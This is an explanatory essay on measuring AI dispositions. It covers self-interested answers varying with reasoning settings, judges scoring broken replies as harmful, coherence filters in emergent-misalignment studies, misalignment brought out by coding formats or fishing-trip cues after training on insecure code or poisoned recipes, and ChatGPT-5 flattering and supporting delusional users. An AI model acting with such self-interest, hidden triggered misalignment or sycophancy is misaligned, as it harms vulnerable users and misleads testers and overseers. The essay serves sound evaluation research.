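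There is strong evidence that the harmful training changed Qwen's weights in a way that matters, because the comparison with reasoning off used the same questions and setting for every copy. But the 75% copy also consistently tends to act well after reasoning. It is therefore more accurate to describe its self-interest as a disposition that depends on the reasoning setting than to treat its behavior in one setting as its true character.

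The reasoning setting matters even without harmful training. The original Qwen model gave acceptable answers on self-interest 95.6% of the time with reasoning on and 82.8% with it off. That gap is about as large as the effect of fully harmful training when reasoning was on. A provider could therefore make a model look less aligned by lowering the default effort, without changing its weights, or hide a real change by raising it. Testers should compare dispositions across effort levels, as they would ability, and include a run with reasoning off if the model allows it.

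Refusals and self-interest also moved separately. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, Qwen's refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.1% to 78.6% with reasoning on, which is within the noise for 35 questions. Acceptable answers on self-interest barely changed, from 95.6% to 96.6%. With reasoning off, refusals fell by 31 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain, while acceptable answers on self-interest appeared to rise slightly. Kaplan hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals without making a model more self-interested.

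The figure of 1.2 points may be slightly too low. Kaplan discarded attempts in which the model ran out of tokens before answering, then asked again, and those long attempts may have shown more of the shift. When he capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens and then required an answer, the 75% copy shifted by 4.4 points. Both of his models are also small, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a shift reasoning would hide in a model such as Claude Opus 5.

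### Broken replies that look harmful

A model that is only producing nonsense can also appear to have a bad disposition when tested. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. One task was ARC, a set of school science questions that the models learned to answer with a single letter.

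Some of the models then gave one-character replies to the safety questions too. A reply of "C" to a request for illegal advice is useless but harmless, yet Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe content, marked many such replies as unsafe.

| Replies that Llama Guard marked as harmful | Before fine-tuning | After training on worked mathematics solutions | After training on single-letter answers |
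|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

The table uses the version of each model that was most accurate on its training task. Both models have high harm rates after training on school science questions, probably because the judge had rarely seen such replies and couldn't classify them properly. For Qwen-3-4B, the harm rate tended to rise as the text became less coherent. Someone who saw the table without the replies could conclude that the training had made both models dangerous.

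Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe this as a lack of capability that the judge mistook for a lack of safety. It could equally be a formatting habit that the training strengthened. They didn't try to recover normal replies with a different prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models had lost the ability to write full answers.

Even for models trained on ordinary instructions, which were less likely to produce nonsense, two measures of safety gave different results. One judge classified each reply as complying or refusing, and Llama Guard classified it as harmful or not. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because some replies engaged with a request without giving dangerous help. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, measured harm fell during training while compliance rose overall, so a tester could describe it as becoming safer or less safe, depending on the measure.

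The results also depended on the choice of requests. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. A change that reverses on a different set of requests is poor evidence of a stable disposition.

### Filtering out incoherent replies

Research on emergent misalignment has a partial safeguard against this error. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task misbehaves widely. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

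Betley and colleagues had a judge model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence, as Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled text can't raise the misalignment rate, even if the judge gives it a low alignment score.

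*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives another purpose for the coherence threshold, which is to exclude refusals that might score low on alignment. But a clear refusal is coherent, so the threshold won't reliably remove it. Domingues and colleagues label refusals separately. They count a refusal as good behavior when the request is dangerous, and leave refusals out of the misbehavior rate when the question has a correct answer.

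The replies that remain after filtering out incoherent ones may not be typical, just as the remaining answers may not be when unreadable ones are excluded from an accuracy score. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent replies from Qwen3-8B by an average of 26.5 points. The misbehavior rates before and after training therefore came from different sets of replies.

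A coherence filter won't catch fluent answers that are wrong because the model has lost knowledge, so Domingues and colleagues also tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. They flagged any model whose ability fell by more than 5 points while its misbehavior rose. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest average shift toward misbehavior, 0.565, so lost ability may explain part of that shift. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points but had an average shift of only 0.217, which shows that similar losses of ability can accompany very different amounts of misbehavior.

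The misalignment rate also depends on small choices in scoring. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and with different rules for scores exactly on a threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, which means many answers could share a score. Changing "below 30" to "30 or below" could then reclassify a large group of answers.

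Unusual but harmless training can also produce high misalignment scores. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B also appeared misaligned after training on several ordinary datasets. After reading the replies, the researchers concluded that the usual method had overestimated misalignment. A comparison therefore needs a control trained on harmless data, like the copies that Kaplan trained on correct advice.

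### Formats that bring out misalignment

A disposition should survive reformatting, but the format can change how often it appears. According to Kaplan's summary of *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Craig Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format.

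Rates this low are hard to measure. Distinguishing 0.68% from twice that rate with 80% power takes about 3,400 independent answers in each format, and repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. The average across nine models is more informative than the result for any one of them.

If the doubling is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The format may have made the answers worse, as it did in many ability tests, and the judge may have scored poor answers as harmful. Or the format may have resembled the code in the training data closely enough to bring back behavior the model learned there.

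Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence in *Conditional misalignment* that the second effect can happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told the model in the system prompt to put its answers in a template for a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%.

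The template alone can't explain this, because the rate under the same template rose with the share of insecure code in the training data. Even after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models first trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained coding cues.

The subject of a question can also bring out misaligned replies. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's replies were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely cause.

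A disposition can be stable and still appear only in certain contexts. If a behavior disappears when the tester changes the format, the tester should try the original format on the old version or on a control trained on harmless data. If that model behaves the same way as the new version, the format is probably responsible. If only the new version misbehaves, and does so across many questions in that format, its training has probably given it a disposition that the format brings out.

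### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

The four conditions are harder to apply to a live service. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to users whose thinking is becoming delusional or conspiratorial. A second model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns. Graders recorded harmful behavior, such as flattery and support for delusions, and protective behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

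The researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with results from mid-August on the same 14 opening prompts. Both tests used the same model name in OpenAI's API. In August, harmful behavior outweighed protective behavior by about ten to one. In October, protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar margin.

This change concerns a choice between aims, because a chatbot that supports a delusion puts pleasing the user ahead of truth and safety. It also appeared across conversations about mania, conspiracy theories and other subjects, so one oddly worded prompt is unlikely to explain it. However, the researchers didn't reword the opening prompts, and they compared the two dates only through the API.

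Random variation is also an unlikely cause. There were only 14 conversations, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between August and October. A change in the simulated user or the judge would probably have affected both models.

The size of the reversal is less certain, because the comparison between the dates relied on GPT-5 as the judge. When human graders scored the October conversations, protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior by only about 2.6 to one. Two human graders' ratings of the same behavior in the same turn correlated at 0.41, which is moderate agreement.

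Kirgis and colleagues didn't measure ability on either date. A model that had lost ability would be unlikely to become better at questioning delusions. But a model that had become better at recognizing delusions might push back more often without any change in its aims.

The hardest condition to check is whether the change arose in the model. According to OpenAI, the model name used in the tests points to the GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the weights may have changed between August and October. A new system prompt or safety filter could also have changed the results. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behavior through the API and 7.4 in the chat interface, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched. Differences outside the weights may well explain that gap.

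The study is good evidence that the service began to treat vulnerable users differently, which matters for safety whether the cause was the model, the system prompt or the filters. It is weaker evidence that the model's dispositions changed. OpenAI could settle that question by running the 14 conversations on the August and October weights with the same system prompt and filters.
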